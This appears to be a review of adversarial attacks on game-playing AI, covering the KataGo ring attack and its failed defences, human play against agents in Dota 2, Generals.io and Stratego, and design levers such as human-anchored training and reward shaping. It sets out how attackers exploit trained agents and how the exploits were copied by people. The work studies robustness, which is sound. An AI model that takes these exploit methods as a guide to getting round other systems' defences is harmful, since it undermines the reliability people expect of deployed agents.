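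*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a hybrid network alternating convolutional and transformer layers played better than convolutional networks and lost much less often to the original ring attacker. Tseng and colleagues describe the hybrid as more robust but still vulnerable. Earlier defences had also looked good against an old attacker, so a harder test would be to train a new attacker against the hybrid itself.

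With the type of network largely ruled out, Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely remaining cause. A program that only plays opponents with its own habits may never explore certain positions. KataGo's developer gives a similar explanation in his comment on *Beyond the Board*. Ordinary Go contains a great many races between large groups, and self-play covers these fairly well. Rings are rare, and what the network learns from other races does not carry over to them well enough. This leaves many separate flaws, and each attacker happens to find one or two and specialises in exploiting them.

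### Did the defence gain ground?

The defence probably did make KataGo harder to beat. The original attack won 97% of games against the undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits. After nine rounds of defence, the best attacker won 59% at that level, and it came from a series of attackers that had used 3.3 times as much computing in total. Attackers from outside the series hardly won at all. Even the attack on the December 2023 version had become narrower, producing almost the same shape inside the ring in every game. Tseng and colleagues take this as a sign that the defence had removed some alternatives.

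The difference in compute also gives defenders some hope. If each fix takes a few dozen GPU-days and each attack several hundred, a defender with enough examples might eventually cover every attack. The bottleneck is finding the attacks, so Tseng and colleagues suggest developing ways to generate them with less compute. They also suggest training against a population, as PSRO does, which might find rings without anyone pointing them out.

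The results on KataGo's main line are less encouraging. Ring attackers won 27% of games at 65,536 visits against the December 2023 version and 56% against the May 2024 version, even though the later version had trained on more attacks. The training needed to beat each version didn't rise steadily either. The attacker that beat the May version needed 293 GPU-days of additional training, compared with 1,098 for the one that beat the December version. It also did better than the earlier attacker against the December version at deep search. The earlier attacker may have settled on a shape that was hard to improve. If so, the difficulty of finding an attack depends partly on luck, and a failed attempt is weak evidence that a defence is sound.

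There is also strong evidence that the network learned particular attacks and not the general idea of a ring. An attacker that started without rings found another kind of ring to use against the ninth defender, and it did so with little compute. If the defender had learned the general idea, the attacker should have had to find something else. Tseng and colleagues compare these failures with a standard they call *human robustness*. A program meets it if there is never a moment when a person of ordinary skill could take over and reliably do much better. None of the defended programs meet it, because an amateur who took over in time could capture the stones inside the ring.

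That standard assumes an all-knowing observer chooses when to hand over control. A real supervisor would have to notice the danger unaided while the program still predicted a win. The supervisor would know enough Go to save the game, but knowing when to intervene would be much harder.

The two readings are compatible. Learning many separate examples leaves the network with fewer weaknesses, so attacks are harder to find, but the defence remains incomplete as long as it fails on new examples. The experiments cannot show whether new examples would run out after 20 rounds or 2,000.

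Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage over defenders. This partly reflects the design of their tests, in which the attacker always trains last, against a victim that has stopped learning. No one trained a tenth defender, but judging by earlier rounds, it would have beaten the ninth attacker within days. The test is realistic for a program that people download and run unchanged, because an attacker can practise against it for months. A program that kept learning during the attack would be harder to beat, and the researchers suggest this as another possible defence.

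### KataGo since 2024

The May 2024 version was not the strongest KataGo available even then. A larger network had come out that month, but Tseng and colleagues would have had to adapt their software to attack it. According to *Extra Networks*, KataGo's page of specialised versions, fixes for particular misjudgements were still going into its training in 2025. Go networks in general are weaker in races between large groups, and very small networks may be especially weak, according to the same page.

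In 2026, KataGo moved to transformers, the kind of network that had failed to stop the ring attack. On 29 July, the project released its first version that supported transformers and described them as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models. On 25 August, it announced that self-play was about to switch to them. By mid-September, the developers thought training problems were still holding the transformers back.

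These networks benefit from years of KataGo's training data, including games that start from ring positions, whereas the earlier transformer that Tseng and colleagues tested learned only from its own games and had no such defence. The newer networks may well resist the known attacks, but the project rates them only by their results against other KataGo networks, and those games would rarely reveal a flaw that all of them share. No one seems to have published a test of the 2026 networks against a new attacker trained to beat them.

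## How learned agents fare against people

How well learned agents do against people depends on how they were trained. A *specialist adversary* trains to beat one opponent, and almost anyone else can beat it. The ring attacker, for example, beats KataGo but loses to beginners. A *generalist agent* trains to play the whole game well against any opponent, and the best of these seldom lose to people.

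### A novice against the ring attacker

Tony Wang, who helped create the attack, is a novice at Go. *Human games*, by FAR AI, one of the research organisations behind the project, records his games against the attacking programs. He beat the strongest ring attacker by 65.5 points in one game and 36.5 in another. He also twice beat the earlier attacker, which tricks KataGo into passing too soon, by more than 250 points on a board with only 361.

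Four games played by a member of the team are weak evidence, so Wang and colleagues also ran the ring attacker for a month on KGS, an online Go server. It played over 2,300 games against the public and reached a rank of around 17 kyu. Kyu grades run from about 30, for a complete beginner, down to 1, followed by the dan grades for stronger amateurs. A 17-kyu player knows little beyond the basics.

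The attacker is so weak against everyone else because it gives up most of the board to set one trap, and it has very little left if the opponent avoids the trap. An expert on the team analysed one game against KataGo that shows this. The attacker played poorly from the start, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90%. A strong human player would have had the same advantage. At move 20 the attacker began the small group that ended up inside KataGo's ring, and from move 74 it slowly surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo could have saved the ring at any time until move 189, with moves that someone who had played for only a few months might have found.

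The test against people had an important flaw, so the rank of 17 kyu reflects how well the attacker plays when it is wrong about its opponent. The attacker plans by predicting its opponent's replies, and in these games it predicted the moves that KataGo would make without search. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of people would have helped much, because their attackers also did poorly against other versions of KataGo. But they did not test this, and accurate prediction had made a big difference in at least one of their experiments against KataGo.

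These results are non-transitive: the novice beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the novice. On the Elo scale, winning 97% of games corresponds to a lead of about 600 points, so the attacker's results against KataGo would put it about 600 points above a superhuman program. At that rating, a novice should have practically no chance against the attacker.

### People copy the attack

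Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the attacker's game records and then tried the ring attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on KGS. In the remaining game he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also won a game after giving the program a nine-stone head start. A top professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

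The attack also worked for Pelrine against other programs. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they searched 100,000 positions per move, and he won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 positions per move. The program that found the attack won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero. It had trained only against KataGo and still predicted KataGo's moves when playing Leela Zero, whereas Pelrine understood the idea and could adjust it to a different opponent. The comparison is rough, because nine games is a small sample and the conditions may have differed, but in this case Pelrine generalised the strategy better than the network that had learned it.

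The blog post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* explains the method for Go players. Its least obvious advice is to start filling the empty points around the ring even if counting them suggests that the race is hopeless. According to the post, most readers could not carry out the method, because it requires sound skills in the rest of the game. A novice can therefore beat the attacker and still be unable to copy it. According to the post's reading of the records, Pelrine had been a 6-dan amateur, roughly comparable to an international master in chess.

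Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited this weakness before their program did. Once the game records were public, other players repeated the attack against KataGo and several other programs. In the comments on the post, readers disagreed about whether this counts as people beating the machine. One argued that a chess player who prepares with a computer still gets the credit for the win. That is a fair way to score the games, but finding this weakness took a great deal of computing, which matters to anyone who relies on people to find such weaknesses.

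### OpenAI Five

Generalist agents are much harder for people to beat. OpenAI trained OpenAI Five from 2018 to 2019 to play Dota 2, an online game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls one hero with its own abilities, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes ten months of self-play, in which the agent played against its latest version in 80% of games and against older versions in the rest.

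The agent had mixed results in its first public matches. In August 2018, it won a best-of-three match against a team of very strong players, including four former professionals, according to OpenAI (2018). The people won the third game after the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for the agent. Later that month, the agent lost two games to top players, although it had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each, according to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018). In April 2019, it beat the reigning world champions 2–0.

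OpenAI then opened the agent to the public for four days, mainly to see whether people could beat it consistently with creative or unusual play. It won 99.4% of its 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. Twenty-nine teams beat it, 42 times in all.

The win rate needs correcting because people often quit when they were losing, and sometimes before the fighting had begun. The agent never quit, so OpenAI counted these 3,140 abandoned games as wins for it, and they make up over two-fifths of its wins. Excluding them barely changes the win rate, because the agent won 4,075 of the other 4,117 games, or 99.0%.

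One team apparently found a way to exploit OpenAI's agent, although the public as a whole could not. According to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*, the team won ten times in a row by consistently "split-pushing", which means attacking in several places at once and avoiding a big fight. The streak is unlikely to be luck, since even a team good enough to win half its games would win a given set of ten only once in 1,024 attempts. Split-pushing also makes sense against this agent, which Berner and colleagues describe as relying heavily on large group battles.

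The conditions of the contest also favored the agent. The agent supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and the rules excluded items that let a player control several units at once. It received all the visible information at every step, whereas a person has to click around the map to find it. These limits matter less for exploits, since they gave people fewer ways to surprise the agent.

### Generals.io and Stratego

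The Generals.io agent of 2026 is a more recent and better documented test. Straka and colleagues ran one unchanged version on the game's public ladder for two months, from April to June, under two accounts. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings. It won 877 games against people and lost 192. The results below are grouped by the opponent's rating at the time.

| Opponent's rating | Agent's wins | Agent's losses | Win rate |
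|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 110 | 48 | 69.6% |
| 90–99 | 263 | 67 | 79.7% |
| 80–89 | 198 | 37 | 84.3% |
| Below 80 | 306 | 40 | 88.4% |

The Generals.io agent's overall win rate of 82% is well below OpenAI Five's 99%, but the two figures are not comparable. The ladder's matchmaking often chose strong opponents, and some of them played the agent dozens of times. The game also hides most of the map, so a weaker player can sometimes win by correctly guessing where the enemy's base is.

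The steady rise down the table is what one would expect of an all-round player. A specialist adversary would win often against its intended victim and do poorly against other opponents. A statistical fit to the games suggests that an opponent would need a rating of about 132 to beat the agent half the time, and the highest-rated person it played was rated 109.

By 20 September, the same version had won 189 games and lost 67 against Mithraaaa, whom the game's community regards as the best player ever, and had won 32 and lost 18 against shimatetsu, the other top-rated player. Nobody who played it at least ten times during the two months won half their games. The closest won nine of 21. If anyone had found a trick as reliable as the ring attack and kept using it, they should have had a run of wins. But people on a ladder play for rating points, and nobody was searching for weaknesses with anything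 like the computing power the Go researchers used.

The Stratego program by Sokota and colleagues, described in *Nature* in 2026, has a similar record on a much smaller scale. It won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 against the game's most decorated player, which leaves little doubt that it was stronger in that match. His true chance of winning a game is less certain. If the games were independent, one win in 20 is consistent with any chance up to about one in four. A person also has little time in 20 games to look for a weakness.

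### Do people get better against an unchanging opponent?

An opponent that never changes should become easier to beat with practice. Most of these agents did not learn while people played them, so in principle one could check the records to see whether people improved.

The Dota games only hint that players learned to beat the agent. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that OpenAI had switched off the agent's learning for the event and that two teams had winning streaks of between three and ten games. According to GamesBeat, players spent an average of two and a half hours against the agent, and one spent nearly 30 hours. The streaks suggest that a few teams found something that worked and kept using it. Showing that players learned would require each team's win rates in its early and late games, which the published totals do not include.

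The Generals.io data come closer, because the top players came back months later. Mithraaaa won 26% of 249 games during the two-month test and two of seven afterwards. Shimatetsu won 40% of 42 games during the test and one of eight afterwards. The later games are too few to show a change, though they give no sign that people were catching up.

The agent's lead over the best other player in the weekly standings grew from 2.7 points in the first week to 16.8 in the last, but this is weak evidence that people were falling behind. The displayed rating is a cautious estimate of skill that rises as a player completes more games, even if the player's skill stays the same, and the site reset the ratings halfway through. Straka and colleagues measured the agent's strength but didn't test whether its opponents improved. They have published every game, so anyone could run that test by putting each opponent's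 games in order.

Laboratory experiments with rock-paper-scissors are more direct evidence, though for a very small game. In *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (2024), Erik Brockbank and Edward Vul had people play many rounds against simple programs. In the first experiment, where each program followed a fixed pattern, people learned to exploit simple patterns in how one move followed another but struggled with more complicated ones. In the second, the programs looked for patterns in the person's own play, and people changed their simple habits but not their more complex ones.

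So people do improve against a fixed opponent when its weakness is simple enough to notice, which agrees with the evidence from larger games. Split-pushing is easy to describe and repeat. The weakness around rings in Go was so rare that nobody noticed it until a program found it, but it was then simple enough for a strong player to learn from game records.

### Why strong agents lose

Several of these defeats began with situations that had hardly ever come up in training. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* describes how a professional called Pajkatt beat an earlier Dota bot, which played one against one, in 2017. He lured it into a fight and then healed himself with items, including a magic wand. The bot was usually very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never faced an opponent who bought a wand so early. At a public event, players tried to beat the bot by any means possible in over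 1,000 games. One successful trick was to get dozens of the small soldiers that fight for each side to chase the player around.

The same thing happened in the fighting game *Super Smash Bros. Melee*. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum, 2017) describes a trained agent that could beat professional players. One player found that crouching at the edge of the stage was enough to defeat it. The agent stopped attacking and eventually fell off the other side. Crouching there is a poor way to fight a competent opponent, which is probably why the agent had so little experience of it.

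In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer explains how a local method of judging groups could fail on a ring. To count the empty points next to a group, each stone could add the empty points it touches to the total it receives from one side, then pass the result on. This works for a line or a branching shape, but in a ring the total can come back to where it started and the same points can be counted again, so the group seems to have far more room than it does.

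The developer also tested this idea by editing misjudged positions so that the ring no longer closed. The misjudgement went away, even when the group inside was still surrounded. This is good evidence that the closed ring causes the error, but weaker evidence for the double counting, since the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained had the same weakness without relying on such passing. The developer estimated that large rings occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, so a method that fails on them would lose very few extra games in self-play.

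More search time does not reliably make up for this lack of experience. Wang and colleagues took five positions in which KataGo still had a winning move and let it search a billion continuations in each, but it chose a losing move every time.

An agent can also over-specialise, knowing a situation well but having only one way of playing it. Early in training, OpenAI Five went for large group fights instead of gathering resources. If it got ahead, it won in under 20 minutes, but if the other team avoided early fights, it couldn't recover and lost slowly. This weakness faded with more training. Straka and colleagues describe a similar problem in an earlier Generals.io agent, which became too aggressive and easy to exploit when trained only on wins and losses, so its makers changed the reward. The new agent reached first place after training for much longer on wins and losses alone, so that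 reward by itself probably didn't cause the problem.

These weaknesses matter more because a frozen policy can react to events within a game but carries nothing over to the next. The team that won ten times with split-pushing faced the same policy every time. Human opponents would probably have tried something else after two or three defeats.

### Agents that adapt to their opponent

The evidence partly supports the view that these are failures of particular agents, and that designers could train others to handle weak or unusual opponents.

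The simplest method is to make the training more varied. OpenAI Five trained with random choices of heroes and items, as well as against older versions of itself. Thousands of teams tried strange things against it, and very few worked. The Generals.io agent trained only against its current self, though the deployed version averaged many recent networks. It won 88% of its games against people rated below 80, and all 14 against a player whose rating never exceeded 53, so weak opponents do not always confuse strong agents.

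However, varied training helps only with the kinds of variety it includes. For training to include a tactic, someone has to know the tactic exists or the training has to come across it by chance. For example, KataGo's training on known rings did not protect it against new ones.

A program that adapts during play doesn't need to foresee every tactic. In *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (2020), Lei Wang, Wenbin Huang and three co-authors built a program that predicts a person's next move from the moves just before it. It combines several predictors, each based on a different number of past rounds, and uses whichever has done best recently. If the person changes habits, the program soon switches to another predictor. Fifty-two people each played 300 rounds against it, and it beat more than 95% of the players.

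This shows that a program can exploit people who are trying to exploit it, but the conditions have to be very favourable. A round takes seconds and each player has only three possible moves, so the program encounters every common situation many times. A whole game of Go or Dota may contain only one example of the tactic that decides it.

People can also mislead an adaptive program. To exploit a person's habits, the program has to depart from random play, so a person who works out how it predicts can set up a false pattern and then break it. A more cautious person can choose moves by rolling a die, which reduces the program's expected advantage to zero, whatever its method of prediction. Even without a die, some people in Brockbank and Vul's experiments hid their simplest habits.

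In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), a robot plays the seeker in hide-and-seek against a hider controlled by a person. The robot starts with a list of strategies the hider might be following and treats them as equally likely. After each observation, it raises the probability it assigns to the strategies that made the observed move likely. It also steers the game towards places where the strategies call for different moves, because the hider's move there best distinguishes between them.

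Suppose there are two possible strategies. In a corridor, both would go straight ahead with a probability of 0.9, so seeing the hider go straight ahead leaves the robot's belief at 50% for each. At a fork, the first strategy would turn left with a probability of 0.9 and the second with a probability of 0.1. If the hider turns left, the belief in the first strategy becomes

0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

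The robot has learned more from one look at the fork than it could from any number of looks in the corridor. It scores each possible move by how close the move is likely to bring the robot to the hider, and how close the move is likely to bring the hider to such a fork.

In simulation and in a demonstration with real robots, this seeker caught the hider sooner than one that explored at random or one that chased the hider whenever it came into view. This result concerns planning rather than an arms race, because the robot did not learn its strategy by playing against people and the hider's side did not train in response. The demonstration also provides little evidence of how the robot would do against a wide range of players. In the paper's other real-robot trials, which involved cooking together, one of the researchers played the human role.

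The method assumes that the person's strategy is on the robot's list and stays the same throughout the game, which limits it against unusual opponents. A person who saw what the robot was doing could walk to the fork, turn left and then double back, and the robot would at first become more confident in the wrong strategy. Adding "pretend to go left" to the list would help against that trick, but, as before, somebody would have to think of the trick first.

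Designers can make agents much harder for people to beat by training them more broadly and by having them adapt during play. Designers have not shown that either method removes every weakness in a large game.

### Why a win is not yet moderation

To moderate an arms race, people would have to limit an agent's advantage after it had trained on the games it lost, and none of the matches described here tested whether they could.

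Events after some of the human wins suggest that people would find it hard to moderate arms races between learned agents. OpenAI Five lost to top players in August 2018 and beat the world champions eight months later. After the public games, OpenAI trained a new agent from scratch in two months, using about a fifth of the computing resources. The new agent won over 98% of its games against the version that the public had faced. OpenAI did not train it to fix the weaknesses that the 29 teams had found, so this doesn't show that their tactics stopped working. But a weakness that people find in one version may be of little use if the developer can replace that version within months.

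People's wins can even help the agent. The online players who found new versions of the ring attack made KataGo stronger, because its developer used their discoveries in training. That is good for anyone who wants a safer Go program, but the players were driving the arms race forward rather than slowing it.

A direct test would need several rounds. People would play an agent, the agent would train on those games, and the same people would play it again, while a second copy trained for just as long without human games. If the people kept winning about as often, and the first copy improved no more than the second, their play would be holding the escalation back. If their win rate fell each time, their games would have become training material for the agent. The experiment would take a lot of computing for a game like Dota, but it should be practical for Generals.io, where the full training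 run took seven days on four processors.

Even a good result in that experiment would apply only to strategic escalation. Go and Dota have no equivalent of backing down from a crisis, because one side must win and winning is the only goal.

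## People who set the rules and the training

A designer can moderate an agent without playing against it, by changing what it learns. The hide-and-seek designers used a penalty near the wall, and KataGo's developer used hand-written positions. Such a change may limit the range of an agent's strategies, their strength, or only how strange they look to people. An agent that plays in a familiar way can still be much stronger and much more aggressive than the people it resembles.

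### Anchoring an agent to human play

The penalty that pulls a learner towards random play can also pull it towards human play. A designer trains a network on records of human games to predict people's moves. This network serves as the *anchor policy*, and the agent is penalized for departing from it. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to planning in chess, Go, Diplomacy and the card game Hanabi.

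Let *Q*(*a*) be the payoff the agent expects from action *a*, *π*(*a*) the probability that it chooses *a*, and λ the strength of the penalty. The agent maximises

Σ *π*(*a*) *Q*(*a*) − λ Σ *π*(*a*) log(*π*(*a*) / anchor(*a*))

The first sum is the expected payoff. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero when the agent copies the anchor exactly. To find the best policy, define

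*π*\*(*a*) = anchor(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ) / *Z*

where *Z* is the number that makes these probabilities add up to one. Solving this for *Q*(*a*) and substituting the result turns the objective into

λ log *Z* − λ Σ *π*(*a*) log(*π*(*a*) / *π*\*(*a*))

The agent's choice of *π* does not affect *Z*. The remaining sum is never negative, and it is zero only if *π* equals *π*\*. The agent therefore does best by choosing each action with probability proportional to anchor(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ).

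Take the game with three hiding places, and suppose that people hide in the first place 60% of the time, the second 30% and the third 10%. The hider's payoff is 1 if it escapes and 0 if the seeker finds it. If the seeker always searches the first place, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Hiding place | People | Hider with λ = 0.1 | Hider with λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | under 0.01% | 57.6% |
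| Second | 30% | 75.0% | 31.8% |
| Third | 10% | 25.0% | 10.6% |

The weakly anchored hider stops using the first place and divides its games between the other two in the human ratio of three to one. The strongly anchored hider barely changes how often it uses each place, so the seeker does best by always searching the first. It finds this hider in 57.6% of games, compared with 33.3% if the hider played optimally.

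A weak anchor doesn't necessarily make the hider predictable. When λ is 0.1, the two sides can reach an equilibrium in which the seeker searches the three places 42%, 35% and 24% of the time (rounded) and the hider uses each a third of the time. The seeker's extra searches of the popular place exactly offset the hider's human habit. In this game, the anchor doesn't make the hider worse off at equilibrium until λ reaches about 0.35.

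Designers can also use the formula to bound the agent's behaviour. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the agent's odds of choosing an action can exceed the anchor's odds by a factor of at most exp(1/λ). That factor is 1.1 when λ is 10 and about 22,000 when λ is 0.1. If people take some drastic action once in 1,000 decisions, an agent with λ at 1 will take it at most 2.7 times in 1,000, whatever its payoff. At that maximum rate, the agent would still have a 24% chance of taking the action at least once in 100 decisions.

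If an action has zero probability under the anchor, its probability stays at zero for any λ, whether the action would be a catastrophe or a brilliant move that nobody has tried. A strong anchor also preserves whatever people do often, so an agent anchored to the records of aggressive players will tend to be aggressive too.

### Diplomacy with and without human data

Experiments with the board game Diplomacy in 2021 and 2022 tested anchoring against people. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. Everyone reveals their orders at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly. In the "no-press" version the players cannot talk, so they can only show whether they want to cooperate through their moves.

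Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player variant, it beat top players who could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. Its average score was 87% over 26 games, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck. But a specialist adversary trained against DORA won 90.5% of their games.

DORA did worse in the seven-player game. If nobody wins outright, each player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of everyone's squares, so seven equally good players average 14.3%. One DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an agent built from human games, averaged 11.0%. One SearchBot among six DORAs averaged 1.1%. DORA therefore played well among copies of itself, but its conventions did not suit agents that played like people.

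Two DORAs from separate training runs were also incompatible. When one copy of either played with six copies of the other, the lone copy averaged 7.5% in one pairing and 3.2% in the reverse. Like the two drivers on a narrow road, each had apparently settled on its own convention. More self-play would not necessarily have led either of them to the human convention.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, then trained two versions of an anchored agent called Diplodocus. In the planning step, each player draws λ at random from a set of weak and strong penalties. The agent therefore plans for a mixture of opponents, some who play much like the people in the human records and others who are more calculating.

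They tested both versions in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, and each agent played 50 games. The players were anonymous and earned an hourly wage, which removed a motive for collusion. The ranks below are by Elo rating among the 43 people and agents who played at least five games.

| Agent | Training | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | self-play, anchored to people | 27% | 1 |
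| Diplodocus-Low | self-play, anchored to people | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | against imitations of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | self-play from scratch | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are 3 to 4 percentage points, so Diplodocus clearly did better than DORA but may not be better than the best people. A person who played 13 games came second, averaging 25%. Three expert players who judged the games without knowing which agent was which all chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest. All three also named a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

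BRBot had no anchor on its own moves. It trained against opponents that imitated people and learned to beat them, yet its tournament score was close to those of the anchored agents. The tournament is therefore good evidence that an agent should learn how people play, but weaker evidence that its own play should stay close to theirs. The gap was wider in a separate comparison against a fixed collection of agents, where the two anchored versions scored 29% and 28% and BRBot scored 18%.

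Starting from human play was not enough to keep an agent close to it. Another agent in that comparison began self-play from an imitation of people, but nothing in its training kept it near that imitation, and it scored 15%. It became worse at predicting real players' moves as it trained, while Diplodocus-High improved its score and still predicted them well.

The anchor on Diplodocus's own moves was very weak. From the second turn onwards, it played with λ at 0.0001. If an action raised its expected score by a tenth of a percentage point, the formula multiplied the action's odds by about 22,000. Human play had more influence on which actions it considered and what it expected other players to do. That influence made the agent less strange to people without limiting its strength, and the score rewarded taking territory, so the result is not evidence that anchoring makes an agent less hostile.

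### The StarCraft league

DeepMind's AlphaStar, published in 2019, combined several kinds of control. StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which each player gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the other. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe a league of 12 learning agents in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Three were main agents, one for each of the game's races, trained to play well against everyone. They played current and past members of the league, with more games against those that beat them most often.

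The other nine existed to find weaknesses. Three *main exploiters* trained only against the current main agents, and six *league exploiters* trained against all the league's past players. The designers periodically reset both kinds of exploiter to a network that imitated people, so that the exploiters would look for new weaknesses. The league trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 distinct players. Its final agents placed above 99.8% of ranked human players.

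In smaller trials on one map, the main agents had an Elo rating of 1,540 without exploiters and 1,824 with both kinds, a gap that corresponds to winning about 84% of games. The exploiters made the race broader and stronger, so they suit a designer who wants an agent with fewer weaknesses, but not one who wants to slow the race.

The designers used games played by people in three ways. They first trained each agent to imitate people, then penalized it for departing from that imitation, and in some games rewarded it for following a strategy sampled from human records, such as the order in which a player put up buildings. In the smaller trials, they added these one at a time.

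| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no further learning | 936 |
| Imitation as the starting point for learning | 1,020 |
| Also a penalty for departing from the imitation | 1,400 |
| Also rewards for following sampled strategies | 1,540 |

The agent without human data was weaker than the game's "very easy" built-in opponent, which had a rating of 418. Learning from an imitation of people added little until the designers also included the penalty, which raised the agent's rating by 380 points.

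Vinyals and colleagues explain this by how hard it is to discover a new strategy in StarCraft. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse when it first builds aircraft, because it does not yet know how to use them. Ordinary learning therefore leads it to build them less often, but an anchor keeps the probability high enough for the agent to learn. In this game, the anchor preserved a range of human strategies and made the agent stronger.

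The designers also limited the agent's actions per minute so that it could not win through superhuman speed, and a professional player approved the limit. Tightening the limit substantially weakened the agent. Relaxing it also weakened the agent, possibly because it spent its training perfecting fast manoeuvres instead of learning varied strategies. A cap on actions limits strength more directly than an anchor does, but its effect on what the agent learns can be hard to predict.

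These results concern the strength of a particular design. The official matches did not test whether people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly, because it played anonymously and opponents did not know they were facing the same agent.

### Rewards that discourage recklessness

*Reward shaping* gives an agent extra rewards during training for progress towards its goal. Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, used it to train the first of two agents for Generals.io, a game in which a player captures land and castles to raise an army and wins by taking the enemy's base. The agent learned first by imitating strong players, then by playing against itself. When it was rewarded only for winning, it usually gathered its army and attacked, which experienced defenders could repel.

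The designers defined a measure of how good a position looks:

φ = 0.3 φ(land) + 0.3 φ(army) + 0.4 φ(castles)

Each term is the logarithm of the agent's amount divided by the opponent's, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. It is zero when the two sides are equal. For each move from position *s* to position *s*′, the agent received its ordinary reward plus

γ φ(*s*′) − φ(*s*)

where γ, at most 1, discounts future rewards. If γ is 1, an agent that captures a castle and then loses it gains nothing overall, because the bonus for the capture cancels the cost of the loss. It cannot collect bonuses by taking the same castle again and again. With a simple bonus for each capture, this loop might have paid better than winning.

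The shaped agent took fewer unnecessary risks, focused on building an advantage, and beat the unshaped one in 71.9% of 2,000 games. Of the changes considered here, this comes closest to a designer making an agent less aggressive and comparing it directly with one trained without the change.

However, this kind of shaping leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, so it can only help the agent find a good policy sooner. The aggression subsided because it was bad play. If constant attack had been the best way to win, a sufficiently capable learner would have arrived at it even with the shaped reward. A designer who wants to rule out an effective but unwanted strategy has to change what counts as success, as Tseng and colleagues did by scoring endless Go games as worse than a heavy defeat.

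The second Generals.io agent, from 2026, became much stronger without human games or shaping. Straka and colleagues also tried pulling it towards several simple hand-designed policies, but this worked no better than rewarding unpredictability. However, the agent trained for much longer than its predecessor, which had 36 hours on one processor. It also used a different type of network, so comparing the two agents does not isolate the effect of shaping. The comparison does suggest that advice from people can reduce the training an agent needs, and that an agent with enough training may not need the advice.

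### Controls that people can adjust later

The levers described so far fix an agent's behaviour before anyone uses it. Researchers at Sony have tried to leave some of the choice to the user. In *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026) trained agents for the racing game Gran Turismo 7 and the combat game Horizon Forbidden West with the reward

*r* = *r*(task) + θ₁*r*₁ + θ₂*r*₂ + …

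The task reward stays the same. Each of the other terms rewards one style, and its weight θ controls how much that style counts. The agent receives these weights as input and trains with many values of them, so a user can change its style later without retraining it.

In Gran Turismo, the user can ask the agent to save fuel or tyres, or adjust how it overtakes and defends. Two numbers, rather than a simple weight, control aggressiveness. They set the size of a zone around other cars in which the agent is penalised during training, and a larger zone teaches it to keep its distance. Horizon has 18 styles, mostly preferences for certain weapons and tactics, and a negative weight can discourage the use of a weapon.

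Capobianco and colleagues report that the agents followed the requested styles closely while still doing their main task. Restraint can make an agent perform worse, since a driver who saves tyres is slower and a fighter with a weak weapon wins less often. A setting can also have unexpected effects, as when a negative weight on saving tyres taught the car to drift, or slide deliberately through corners.

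A style weight makes an action less appealing but does not forbid it. Suppose ramming another car earns the agent 1 point by improving its finishing position, and the style penalty is 0.5 points. The agent will still ram whenever it has no better option. Users can also control only the styles for which somebody wrote a reward before training. The opponents in Horizon are machines that the game's makers programmed, so the results there do not show whether an agent would stay restrained against an opponent that learned to exploit its restraint.

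Players can also change the game itself. Torii, Murakami and Ochiai (2026), in *Comparing Experiences of Speech-Driven Game Modification*, built a fighting game called PATCH FIGHTER with 91 adjustable parameters covering physics, combat, characters' moves, visuals and sound. After each game, a language model reads what the players have said, along with statistics from recent games, and proposes new settings. A fixed program then rejects changes to parameters that do not exist and limits each value to its permitted range.

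Twenty-seven pairs of acquaintances tried it in three ways: each person alone against a computer opponent, the two against each other, and the two watching computer players fight. Average enjoyment on a seven-point scale was 5.26 for playing alone, 5.75 for playing each other and 4.96 for watching. Of the 54 people, 43 said they would most like to repeat playing each other. In interviews, pairs said they disliked watching because they could not try the changes themselves.

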